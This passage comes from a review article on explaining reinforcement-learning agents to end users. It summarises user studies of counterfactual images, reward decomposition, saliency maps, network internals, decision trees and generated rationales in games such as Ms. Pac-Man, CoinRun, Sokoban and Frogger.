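Participants had to identify what had gone wrong in four kitchens by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it. This is why guessing would be right only one time in 16. The 37 people with generated pictures did better than the 33 without them in every kitchen:

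| What the researchers changed | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the agent needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the agent needed | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the agent needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |

In the last row, common sense suggests the wrong cause, because a person making coffee wouldn't be disturbed by the absence of something irrelevant. Only one person in the control group found the right cause. The pictures helped ten people find it, but most of the people who saw them still didn't, perhaps because they noticed the difference and dismissed it.

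Participants with pictures reported a much lower workload (p ≈ .0001). They averaged 3.55 minutes per kitchen, compared with 3.68 for the control group, so the extra material didn't slow them down as it had in Four Towers. They also reported more trust (p ≈ .034), which is strange because the agent had just failed or struggled in all four kitchens. The extra trust was deserved if they were rating the error reports, but it may not have been if they were rating the agent.

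Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to its single kitchen because they needed agents that would fail at a simple task. They acknowledge that the reverse model's pictures would be less reliable for states the agent rarely visited in training. Those are often the states where the agent's behaviour surprises users.

### Explanations that people can act on

Both Georgia Tech studies are based on the argument that end users need explanations they can act on. Users can't retrain the agent, but they can often change the surroundings its policy responds to. Someone who learns that a robot is avoiding the stairs can block them off. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a warehouse worker learns from the picture that a pallet's colour matters to the agent, and can then swap the pallet. Users couldn't work out either remedy from a Q-value.

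Neither study tested whether people could do this. Participants predicted routes or diagnosed failures, but none changed a kitchen to see whether the agent then made coffee. Diagnosis is a large part of the task when the remedy is to put an object back where it was, but a smaller part when the user wants something the agent has never done, because no picture from the agent's past will show how to get it.

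Users may also be unable to change the conditions that determine an action. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and ordinary causal explanations of smart-home behaviour in a study with 17 people. The counterfactual explanation suggested a specific remedy when the user could change a relevant condition, but when the user could change none of them, it gave the same information as the causal explanation in different words.

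People can also act on an explanation without intervening. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system that recommended drug doses or school courses. They sorted the answers into 60 kinds of action. Mental actions, such as judging whether to rely on the system or setting expectations, came up 2,190 times, compared with 470 for actions involving the system or the outside world. The interviews were about imagined systems that give advice, not learning agents that act. Still, they suggest that an explanation can be useful to people who never intervene, as long as it helps them decide when to leave the agent alone.

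### Consequences, contrast or plain words

Unlike bare Q-values, most of the explanations in these studies describe future consequences, compare the agent's action with another one, and use ordinary language. No experiment varied these features separately, but some comparisons narrow down which ones matter.

Information about the future can't be enough by itself. Q-values are entirely about the future, and those in the experiential study also compared the agent's route with the alternative, but they still seemed to help less. An explanation can also help without being about the future. The pictures of kitchens showed how things should have been at that moment, without any rewards or later events, and they produced the largest gains in this group of studies.

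Those pictures also show that people can learn without an explanation in words. Words can help, but their content matters. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with explanations from the paper's language-model method than with fixed templates or a reduced version that used only the agent's state, and about as well as people who read explanations by human experts. The templates and the reduced version were also in words, so the advantage must have come from the content or wording of the better explanations.

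Explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one the user expected have more direct support, though from studies of other kinds of system. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested an AI that recommended exercises to 628 people. Some read only the reasons for the recommendation. Others read how it differed from the choice a model predicted a person would make, and they became significantly better at choosing exercises by themselves than the first group. A contrast with a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach less, but that difference was only marginally significant. Participants were learning about exercise, not the AI, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

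*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found less benefit. BDI agents follow goals and plans that programmers write, and the study used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The 104 participants read full explanations, shorter ones that covered only the contrast, or none. Those who read the contrastive version trusted the agents more than those who read the full version, but not significantly more than those who read no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people with no explanation were more confident that the agent had acted correctly than people with a full one. The study measured trust and opinions, not whether people could predict the agents' behavior, so it doesn't contradict the gains in understanding reported above. It suggests that a long explanation can give people reasons to doubt an agent that is working properly.

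Winikoff's results also show how a contrast can fail. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Participants preferred the full explanation, probably because tossing had never occurred to them and the shorter contrastive one left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff recommends letting users state their own alternative.

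The experiential study avoided this problem by allowing only two routes and making sure that everyone's first guess was wrong, so the first explanation always addressed a surprise. A household robot has far more options. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to let people type the alternative themselves, as a specific action or a general description of how the agent should behave. The system simulates the result and can compare the expected rewards of both courses of action, broken down by reward type. Its usefulness would depend on whether such simulations stay accurate outside small test environments. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of learning agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

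## Can users tell what goal an agent is pursuing?

A user who can predict an agent's next move may still not know its goal. Knowing the goal helps the user anticipate what the agent will do in situations that nobody has explained. In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published an experiment on whether four kinds of explanation reveal an agent's goal. Participants identified the right goal 53.0 percent of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, and between 22.5 and 34.9 percent of the time with the other three kinds. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

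### Four goals in the same maze

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with different rewards:

| Goal | Reward | Best way to play |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot, or about every two or three steps | Clear the maze and avoid ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 per pill or ghost, or about every 20 to 30 steps | Eat a pill, then hunt the ghosts |
| Survive | +0.5 for every step | Stay far from ghosts and use pills for protection |
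| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step | Run into a ghost as soon as possible |

No sensible player would pursue the last goal. The researchers included it because explanations should also reveal behaviour that makes no sense to people.

A program picked 20 varied screens on which the choice of move mattered, five from each agent's play. Any agent could act on any screen, so the researchers used four kinds of explanation for what each of the four agents would do on each screen, which produced 320 questions. Each of the 100 participants answered 16 of them, four for each kind of explanation. For each question, they saw one screen and one explanation, chose one of the four goals and said how confident they were, without being told whether they were right.

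### Splitting a Q-value by time step

One of the explanations used temporal reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the reward expected at each future step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, showed that this is always possible because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + γ³E[r₄] + …

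At the Pac-Man junction, where γ was 0.9, turning left led to two pieces of fruit worth 4 points each and turning right led to a ghost worth 10. The decomposition looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

The user can now see that the agent prefers left because its rewards come sooner, although right offers more points in total. But each entry is still an average, so it doesn't show whether a reward is certain or only likely. The user can tell only if every reward is either zero or the same fixed amount. For example, if each dot is worth 1 point, an expected reward of 0.8 (before discounting) means an 80 percent chance of eating a dot at that step.

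Countless lists of numbers add up to 7.6, so the parts can't be worked out from the total and the network has to learn them separately. Suppose Pac-Man turns left and eats the first fruit. In the new situation, the network's estimates for the best move are 4, 0, 0 and so on. The training program multiplies these by 0.9, shifts them one step later and puts the 4 points just received in front, which gives 4, 3.6, 0. It then moves the network's earlier estimates for turning left towards this list. A final output covers all the rewards beyond the last separate step.

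Designers can add this to an existing agent, but they have to retrain it. The retrained Atari agents played about as well as the originals. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version that predicted 25 steps ahead scored 2,756 points, compared with 2,433 for the original. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method that trains separate predictors and leaves the agent unchanged. These predictors can also estimate when an event will happen, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man, or divide each step's reward by type.

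### What participants saw

For the experiment, the agents predicted their next 40 rewards. Towers suspected that people without technical knowledge would struggle with a chart of 40 bars, so he had GPT-4o, a language model, summarise the numbers in a sentence. He told it to describe when rewards would come, whether they followed a regular pattern and whether they were positive or negative, and to ignore values close to zero. Participants saw the sentence together with the chart.

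Such summaries can distort the prediction. In one of Towers's examples, from the game Breakout, the largest expected reward was 0.27. Breaking a brick earns 1 point, so the agent expected about a 27 percent chance of breaking one at that step. GPT-4o described this as likely, "with a high level of confidence". In a Pac-Man example, one summary put the rewards six or seven steps apart, while another of the same numbers listed nine dots four steps apart on average. Towers doesn't report how many summaries in the experiment contained such mistakes, and a newer language model might make fewer.

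To make the videos, a program searched a record of past play for the situation most like the one on the screen. It compared situations by the activity they produced inside the agent's network, which it condensed into 16 numbers. The video then showed what happened next in the recorded game. The video is easy to follow, but the agent may act differently this time than it did in the recording.

The third explanation was a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights the parts of the input relevant to the chosen action. The fourth was a sentence that stated the agent's next move.

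### Which goals people recognised

The table shows how many answers were correct out of roughly 100 for each goal and explanation.

| Goal | Video | Reward summary | Saliency map | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 27 | 25 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 27 | 46 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 16 | 26 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **53.0%** | **34.9%** | **22.5%** | **28.7%** |

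People beat chance on every goal only when they watched the video. They did worst on the agent that ate dots, more often thinking it wanted pills and ghosts than dots. Both agents move around the maze eating whatever is in their path, so a few seconds of play may not be enough to tell them apart. In 28 answers, people also thought the agent trying to lose a life wanted pills and ghosts, perhaps because running into a ghost looks much like hunting one.

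One participant couldn't tell whether an agent's goal was to be eaten or whether it was trying to escape and "was just a little bit rubbish". Viewers can't settle this from a video, because a strange goal and a lack of skill can produce the same behaviour. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes played badly even when judged by the agents' own goals.

The reward summary's success came almost entirely from one goal. People recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 percent of the time, but were right only about 30 percent of the time for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. Few people chose that goal for the other agents. Excluding those answers, participants were right about the agents with positive rewards 32 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from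 guessing among three goals. Participants seem to have learned only whether the rewards were positive or negative, and about half did not learn that.

The predictions were enough to tell all four agents apart. The surviving agent expected the same reward at every step, the dot eater expected one every few steps, and the hunter expected long gaps between rewards. But people had to work out which goal each pattern matched. They mistook the surviving agent for the dot eater 42 times and recognised it only 27 times, probably because a steady stream of rewards sounds like eating a row of dots.

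Towers thinks that participants lacked the technical knowledge to make this connection. That may be true, but the 39 of 100 participants who had some experience of AI did no better across the four explanations than the others (33.0 compared with 36.2 percent). A more likely problem is that the chart's bars showed only when rewards would arrive, whereas the bars that helped people in the study by Septon and colleagues split the expected reward by source.

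People who read a sentence describing the agent's next move recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46 percent of the time, partly because they often chose "survive" whichever agent they were judging. The sentence also gave them little information about the goal, since agents with different goals shared the same best move on nine of the 20 screens. Some participants complained that the sentence described an impossible move, such as going right into a wall.

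### Why the saliency maps suggested the wrong goals

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often thought that the dot eater and the surviving agent were pursuing pills and ghosts, and that the hunter was trying to survive. They were furthest off about the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they mistook for the dot eater in 37 answers and recognised in only 16.

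Towers and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between people and networks. When people infer a goal from a saliency map, they assume that the agent responds to the same things they would need if they had that goal. If dots are bright on the map, they conclude that the agent wants dots, but dots can affect a network's choice for other reasons. One participant couldn't tell whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or items the agent wanted. Others said the maps were hard to interpret without seeing any movement.

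This explanation fits the earlier evidence that people read too much into saliency maps, but the pattern of errors could also be chance. If people had guessed, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. In a standard statistical test on the published counts, people's answers did not clearly depend on which agent they were judging (p ≈ .20). So the experiment shows that these maps didn't help people identify goals, but it doesn't show that the maps pushed people towards particular wrong answers.

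The task was also a harsh test of saliency maps, because each map explained a single decision, but participants had to infer a goal the agent would pursue over hundreds of steps. A user who saw many maps of the same agent might notice that it always reacted to ghosts. Participants could not do this because each question could be about a different agent.

### Confident and wrong

People were confident or very confident in 54 percent of their answers, but only 38 percent of those confident answers were right. When the videos are excluded, only 29 percent were right, which is barely better than guessing.

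After answering the questions on each kind of explanation, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when "very confident" | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next move | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
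| Reward summary | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

Accuracy generally rose with confidence only when people watched the videos. People who were very confident after reading the agent's next move were right less often than chance, although there were only 48 such answers. A short sentence about a move is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken that for understanding the agent. They rated these sentences almost as highly as the videos, although they learned far less from them.

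By contrast, participants gave the reward summary the lowest ratings for ease, understanding and overall confidence, although it came second in accuracy. One wrote that they "hadn't got a clue" how to read the charts. The 32 people who said they had understood little or nothing from the summaries were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the 40 who said they had mostly or completely understood them. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust the ratings.

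Towers and colleagues describe the participants as overconfident. The experiment supports this only loosely, because "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Someone who ticked it may have meant only that their answer was better than a guess. The more serious problem is that, without the video, people's confidence was almost no guide to when they were right, and an end user needs such a guide to decide when to step in.

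The researchers also see this pattern of poor performance and high confidence in the studies by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, but the similarity is only partial. Users' ratings were a poor guide to their understanding in those experiments too. However, reward bars and altered pictures did improve understanding, often without making users more satisfied. Users can therefore fail to notice a good explanation as well as overrate a bad one.

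Towers had himself relied on ratings in an earlier survey, in which 26 student volunteers judged explanations of agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Three used video. The first showed a similar situation, the second showed an example of the skill the agent seemed to be using, and the third added a written description of that skill. The other two explanations were saliency maps. On a five-point scale, the videos averaged 3.5, 3.3 and 4.0, and both kinds of map averaged 2.5. When students compared a video with a map, they preferred the video 83.3 percent of the time.

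That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentages for each pair of explanations are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that only six people judged each pair. Towers also later criticised the survey because students rated whether they could predict the agent's next action but never had to predict one. Still, the students' preference for videos of similar situations over saliency maps fits the goal experiment, in which people learned more from such videos than from another kind of saliency map. The goal experiment didn't include the students' favourite, the video with a written description, so nobody has tested whether it deserved its high rating.

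### What the video was compared with

Towers and colleagues point out that the two most accurate explanations, the video and the reward summary, were designed to explain the agent's future. But the reward summary helped with only one goal, so the evidence that information about the future helps comes mainly from the video. The video also had a simpler advantage, since it was the only explanation that showed the agent playing.

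In many of the experiments described earlier, every group watched clips of the agent, and all but the control group also received an explanation. Here, the clips were one of the explanations, and people who received a different one saw only a still screen. The 53.0 percent for the video is therefore close to what a control group in those experiments might have scored. It shows that people can learn more about an agent's goal by watching it for a few seconds than by studying a saliency map or a reward chart of a single moment. A random clip of the same agent might have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show that the clip had to come from a similar situation.

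A group that saw random clips would have answered this question. Another group could have seen the clips with a reward summary or saliency map, to test whether either adds anything to watching the agent. This second comparison is more useful for end users, who can usually watch their agent anyway. Towers suggests combining videos with reward predictions, and splitting the predictions by source as well as by time, but he did not test either idea.

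There is no upper benchmark either. Towers mentions an expert user who also took the survey but doesn't report that person's score. Without an expert score, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the participants and how much from the explanations. Perhaps nobody could have told the goals apart on some questions.

Participants also got little practice, with only four questions per explanation. Their accuracy didn't improve during the survey, which is unsurprising because they were never told whether their answers were right. Some found the instructions confusing, and others said the pictures were too small or the videos too short. The survey checked at the start that participants understood the task, but it didn't check later that they were still paying attention. The average time per answer fell from more than 30 seconds to about 15.

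Some participants may have rushed. Those who took longer tended to do better (correlation 0.325), and almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the goal questions scored above 35 percent. Clearer instructions and more practice might raise scores, particularly for the reward summary, because its charts contained information that most participants never managed to use.

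## Explaining what happens inside the network

Between receiving a picture and choosing an action, an agent's network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. In the goal experiment, a program chose the videos by comparing the activations that different situations produced, but participants never saw the activations. Other researchers try to explain them directly. Some of these explanations need a specialist to read them, while others look simple enough for almost anyone.

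### Mapping the situations an agent treats as alike

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped which situations a deep Q-network treats as similar. They applied the same method to Pac-Man, Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record 120,000 game states with the 512 activations that each one produces in the network's last hidden layer.
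2. Compress the 512 numbers to 50, then use the t-SNE algorithm to place each state as a point on a flat map. States with similar activations end up close together.
3. Colour the points by the agent's value estimates or by facts about the game, such as how many dots are left or how close the nearest ghost is.
4. Look for groups of points, and examine the screens in each group to see what they have in common.

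In Breakout, one group contained states in which a bug had let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The agent valued these states as highly as those with a finished tunnel, which suggests that the network had learned something about how the game works and not only what it looks like.

The Pac-Man map revealed a fault in training. States in which a bonus box was visible formed their own group, and the agent gave them a low value. The box was worth 100 points, but the training program capped every reward at 1, so the box counted for no more than a single dot. A developer can fix this by changing how the program scales rewards.

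An end user would get little from the map itself. Even a specialist needs a program written for each game to extract the facts used for colouring. The finding most likely to interest a user was that Pac-Man collected the four bonus dots in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left. But Zahavy and colleagues learned this from a chart of when the agent collected each dot, so a user could have discovered it by watching a few games. Some of their other interpretations were speculative, including the claim that the agent mistook a diver for an enemy, which Atrey and colleagues later criticised.

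The team also built a program that forms the groups automatically and draws arrows between them to show the agent's moves. They limited the charts to between 15 and 25 groups because larger ones were too cumbersome to analyse. They suggest using the program for shared autonomy, in which a person and an agent share control. This could help end users who never see the chart, for example by warning them when the agent enters a group of states in which it often fails.

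### Finding the features that detect coins and saws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) looked for parts of a network that respond to particular objects. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and chasms to reach a coin. A program combined units in one layer into a small number of features. It then collected the patches of screen that activated each feature most strongly, and the researchers used these patches to name the features. One feature clearly corresponded to a coin, but they could label another only as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

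The program also estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network misclassified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

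The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features helped explain some of these failures. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted towards the buzzsaw and detected it again too late.

To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted what caused it to fail:

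| Version of the agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, which is much better evidence of what a feature does than a plausible label. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the extra collisions with enemies moving right. But the agent also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers made the saws invisible on the screen, the original agent hit them in 32.20 percent of levels, far more often than the edited agent hit visible ones.

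The method also works better for agents trained on more levels. Two researchers judged what share of the features they could interpret in agents trained on different numbers of levels. Averaged over both researchers and two agents, the share was 20 percent with 100 training levels and about 84 percent with 100,000. The researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one considered 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75 percent. End users are unlikely to do better with the same pictures.

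Developers and safety testers can use this method to find out why an agent fails and check whether a repair worked. End users would have no use for the features themselves, but could use a sentence based on them, such as "It forgets about hazards it can't currently see."

### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) produced something an end user might be able to read directly. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning helps. The agent was not given a model of the game to plan with.

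Each layer of the network holds 32 activations for every square of the grid. The researchers trained a simple program, called a linear probe, to predict from a square's activations which way the agent will next push a box off it. The probe has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never) and 32 weights for each, 160 in all. It multiplies the activations by each answer's weights, adds up the results and chooses the answer with the highest total. If a square had only two activations, 3 and 1, weights of 2 and 0 would give "right" a score of 6, and weights of 0 and 4 would give "never" a score of 4, so the probe would answer "right".

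The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network, so they also trained probes on the board alone, and these performed far worse.

When the answers are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch the agent plan a short route, drop it because it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. They could also steer the agent into making and carrying out a different plan by changing the activations that represented the original one. So the arrows reflect something that affects the agent's behaviour, although they often contain mistakes, such as a missing step.

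The study was about how networks plan and is mainly for other researchers, but someone who knows nothing about networks can still see that an arrow leads from a box to a target. If someone could make similar probes for a warehouse robot, a worker could see where it was about to go. A specialist would still have to choose what to look for and train the probes, and other agents' activations may not match squares so neatly.

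### Why researchers doubt that internals suit end users

The most common objection, which Cheng and colleagues raised about clusters of behaviour, is that end users lack the necessary knowledge. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) argue that exposing an AI system's mechanisms is not enough unless end users can easily understand the presentation. Towers goes further, arguing that nobody could understand the full decision-making of a model with thousands or billions of parameters, so any explanation of it must be an approximation. These arguments are convincing for a map of 120,000 points but much weaker for the Sokoban arrows, which are easier to read because they leave out almost everything about the network.

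Another objection is that internals describe parts of an agent and not its purposes. This follows from Towers's broader argument that a full explanation must include the future rewards, goals or actions that a decision is meant to produce, partly because people often explain their own decisions this way. A user who knows that a coin detector was active knows what the agent detected, but not why it jumped. However, the objection depends on which internals the explanation describes. The arrows come from inside the network, and they show what the agent plans to do with each box.

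The remaining objection is that explanations of a network's internals mostly suggest repairs that end users can't make. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) separates the needs of developers and end users, as Gyevnar and Towers did. It cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanations in deployed AI systems were engineers debugging their models. The objection also fits the Georgia Tech researchers' argument that end users need explanations they can act on.

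Bhatt's survey of who was using explanations doesn't show who could benefit from them. End users can't edit a buzzsaw detector or change how a training program caps rewards, but they can still act on an explanation. For example, someone who knows that a robot forgets hidden hazards can watch it more closely in a crowded room.

Internals don't always help specialists either. Rachum and colleagues cite *Pando* (2026), in which Zhong and colleagues found that most methods for looking inside a language model were no better for auditing it than prompting it on the same budget. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark in which an AI coding agent repairs deliberately broken reinforcement learning agents with the help of different explanation methods. They will score each method by how well the repaired agents perform compared with agents repaired without any explanation. They have not yet reported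 results.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

There is some evidence that people can learn concepts extracted from a network. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from it. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

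This is evidence against the idea that a network's knowledge is too alien for people to learn, but we can infer much less from it about end users. Grandmasters have spent years learning to see patterns in chess positions, and someone who barely knows the rules might see nothing in the same examples. There were also only four grandmasters, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. And they were learning to play better chess, which is a different skill from predicting when AlphaZero will make a mistake.

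The grandmasters learned concepts taken from inside the network by practising on chess positions, which they already knew how to read. The videos in the goal experiment used internals in a similar way. Internals may therefore help end users more when they are used to choose examples than when they are shown directly, though the goal experiment didn't test this.

### Rewriting the policy in a readable form

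Another approach is to replace the network's calculations with something short enough to read, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. For example, a self-driving car's tree might have it move left if there is a car close ahead and the left lane is free. Saulières lists 54 works in which the agent learns a readable policy from the start and 34 in which researchers train a readable model to imitate a finished agent. A tree that the agent itself uses shows exactly how it decides, but an imitation is only approximate, and Towers warns that it may decide very differently from the original.

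Tambwekar and Gombolay tested which readable form helps people most. They recruited 231 people online and showed each a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. Participants then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next. Finally, they made the same four predictions with the car's complete policy in front of them, as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four versions contained the same rules.

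The main score took people's confidence into account:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

For each prediction, δ is +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and c runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident". Someone who was moderately confident throughout (0.6) and went from two right answers out of four to all four would score 2.4 − 0 = 2.4.

By this measure, people with the tree did about 2.5 points better than people with the simplified text, and people with the program did about 1.4 points better. Out of four predictions, people with the tree got an estimated 1.26 more correct than people with the simplified text and 1.14 more than people with the ordinary text. These differences are large given that the explanations contained the same information.

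Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although it had helped them less. They rated the program as harder to use than all the other formats, and one called it "functionally useless", but they didn't find the tree hard to use. The format made no significant difference to trust.

The best format for people without a technical background is less clear. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that participants with little experience of computer science scored relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the tree's overall lead, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. Perhaps the tree still led among participants without that experience, but by less.

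The experiment also had no group that repeated the predictions without an explanation, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from seeing the same clips twice. And it avoided the hardest part of explaining a network, which is extracting its policy. The car's policy came from a collection of 200 that people had written for this task, with at most three levels of questions.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man, used a network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers, and fitted a decision tree that imitated the agent using these numbers. The full tree scored almost exactly as many points as the agent. The published tree has only three levels so that people can read it, so it is not the tree that achieved this score.

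The bigger problem is that the 16 numbers have no names. In one example, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81 (above its threshold of 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97) and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). The researchers had a language model turn this into sentences, but the explanation was still that the agent acted "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". A reader can follow every step without learning whether Pac-Man was chasing a ghost or running from one.

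Fifty people used the tree to work out the agent's action in four situations and then rated their trust in it. Qian and colleagues present the answers and ratings only as charts and don't report overall accuracy. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study can't show this because it had no control group or other explanation for comparison. The task mainly tested whether people could follow a flow chart. It is also unclear which tree the participants used, because the published one begins with feature 13, while the values listed for the four questions cover only features 2, 4 and 12.

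The same paper contains a more promising example that the team did not test on people. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent receives quantities such as its speed and tilt instead of a picture. Under the tree's rules, the craft fires its main engine when it is falling fast enough and not turning too far one way. Many end users could understand that. But the tree for another agent in this game chose the same action as the agent in 78 percent of situations and earned only 45.6 percent of the agent's score. A user who learned such a tree perfectly would still have a poor idea of how well the agent lands.

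### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have shown end users a network's activations, features or plans and compared those users with a control group. Iyer and colleagues' object saliency maps show only how objects on the screen affect the agent's output, although they describe the maps as a visualisation of the agent's internal states. Their null result is therefore evidence about saliency, not internals. The two studies of decision trees tested rules that stood in for a network, and neither included a group that received no explanation.

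The judgement that internals are unsuitable for end users therefore rests on argument. That argument is strong for raw activations and unnamed features, which even researchers struggle to interpret, but weak for explanations that present internals in terms the user already understands. The Sokoban arrows would be a good test case. One group could watch the agent solve several puzzles, while another watched the same puzzles with the arrows drawn on the board. Both groups would then see new puzzles and predict which box the agent would move to which target, and where it would get stuck. This final test must omit the arrows, because people could otherwise read the answers from them.

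## Giving the reasons a person would give

A program can produce a human-like reason without any access to how the agent decides. At the Pac-Man junction, most players would say something like "I went for the fruit because it was right next to me." A program trained on enough players' comments could write that sentence from the picture and the move alone. The fruit may not be why the agent turned left, however. Researchers study that separately, by comparing what affects the agent with what affects a person. Almost all the user studies are about the generated sentences.

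### Turning players' comments into explanations

The best-known rationale generator explains moves in Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a comment. From these they wrote rules that generate similar sentences for any situation, so that they would know which kind of sentence was right for each move. They trained a network on the generated sentences and tested it on moves it had not seen. The network produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how crowded the map was, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common kind. The network had learned to write sentences that suit the situation, but they may not give the agent's actual reason for moving.

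Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, used players' own words instead of generated ones:

1. Sixty people play a version of Frogger that pauses for ten seconds after each move, while a microphone records why they made it. Software transcribes the comments and the players correct them, which yields more than 2,000 examples.
2. A program writes each board as a string of symbols and adds the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
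3. One network, the encoder, reads the string. A second, the decoder, writes a sentence word by word and learns which symbols matter most for each word.
4. After training, the system receives a new board and move and writes what a player might have said.

This process does not use the agent's Q-values, so any two agents that make the same move on the same board would get the same rationale, even if they were pursuing opposite goals. Rationales generated this way could not have distinguished the Ms. Pac-Man agents in the goal experiment whenever those agents had the same best move.

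The 2019 system had two versions. The focused version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and wrote short reasons, for example that cars were to the left and in front. The complete version received the whole board and wrote longer reasons about what might happen next. The researchers had found that a learning agent could play Frogger well while seeing only part of the board. If the complete version explained such an agent, it could mention a log that the agent couldn't see.

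### What people thought of the rationales

In the 2018 study, 53 people imagined they had to stay inside a protective dome while robots fetched their food. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves, and one displayed the numerical values of its actions. Participants ranked the robot that gave rationales as significantly more satisfying than the one that announced its moves (p = .0059) and the one that displayed numbers (p < .001). One participant wrote that the robot that gave rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot", though another complained that it talked too much.

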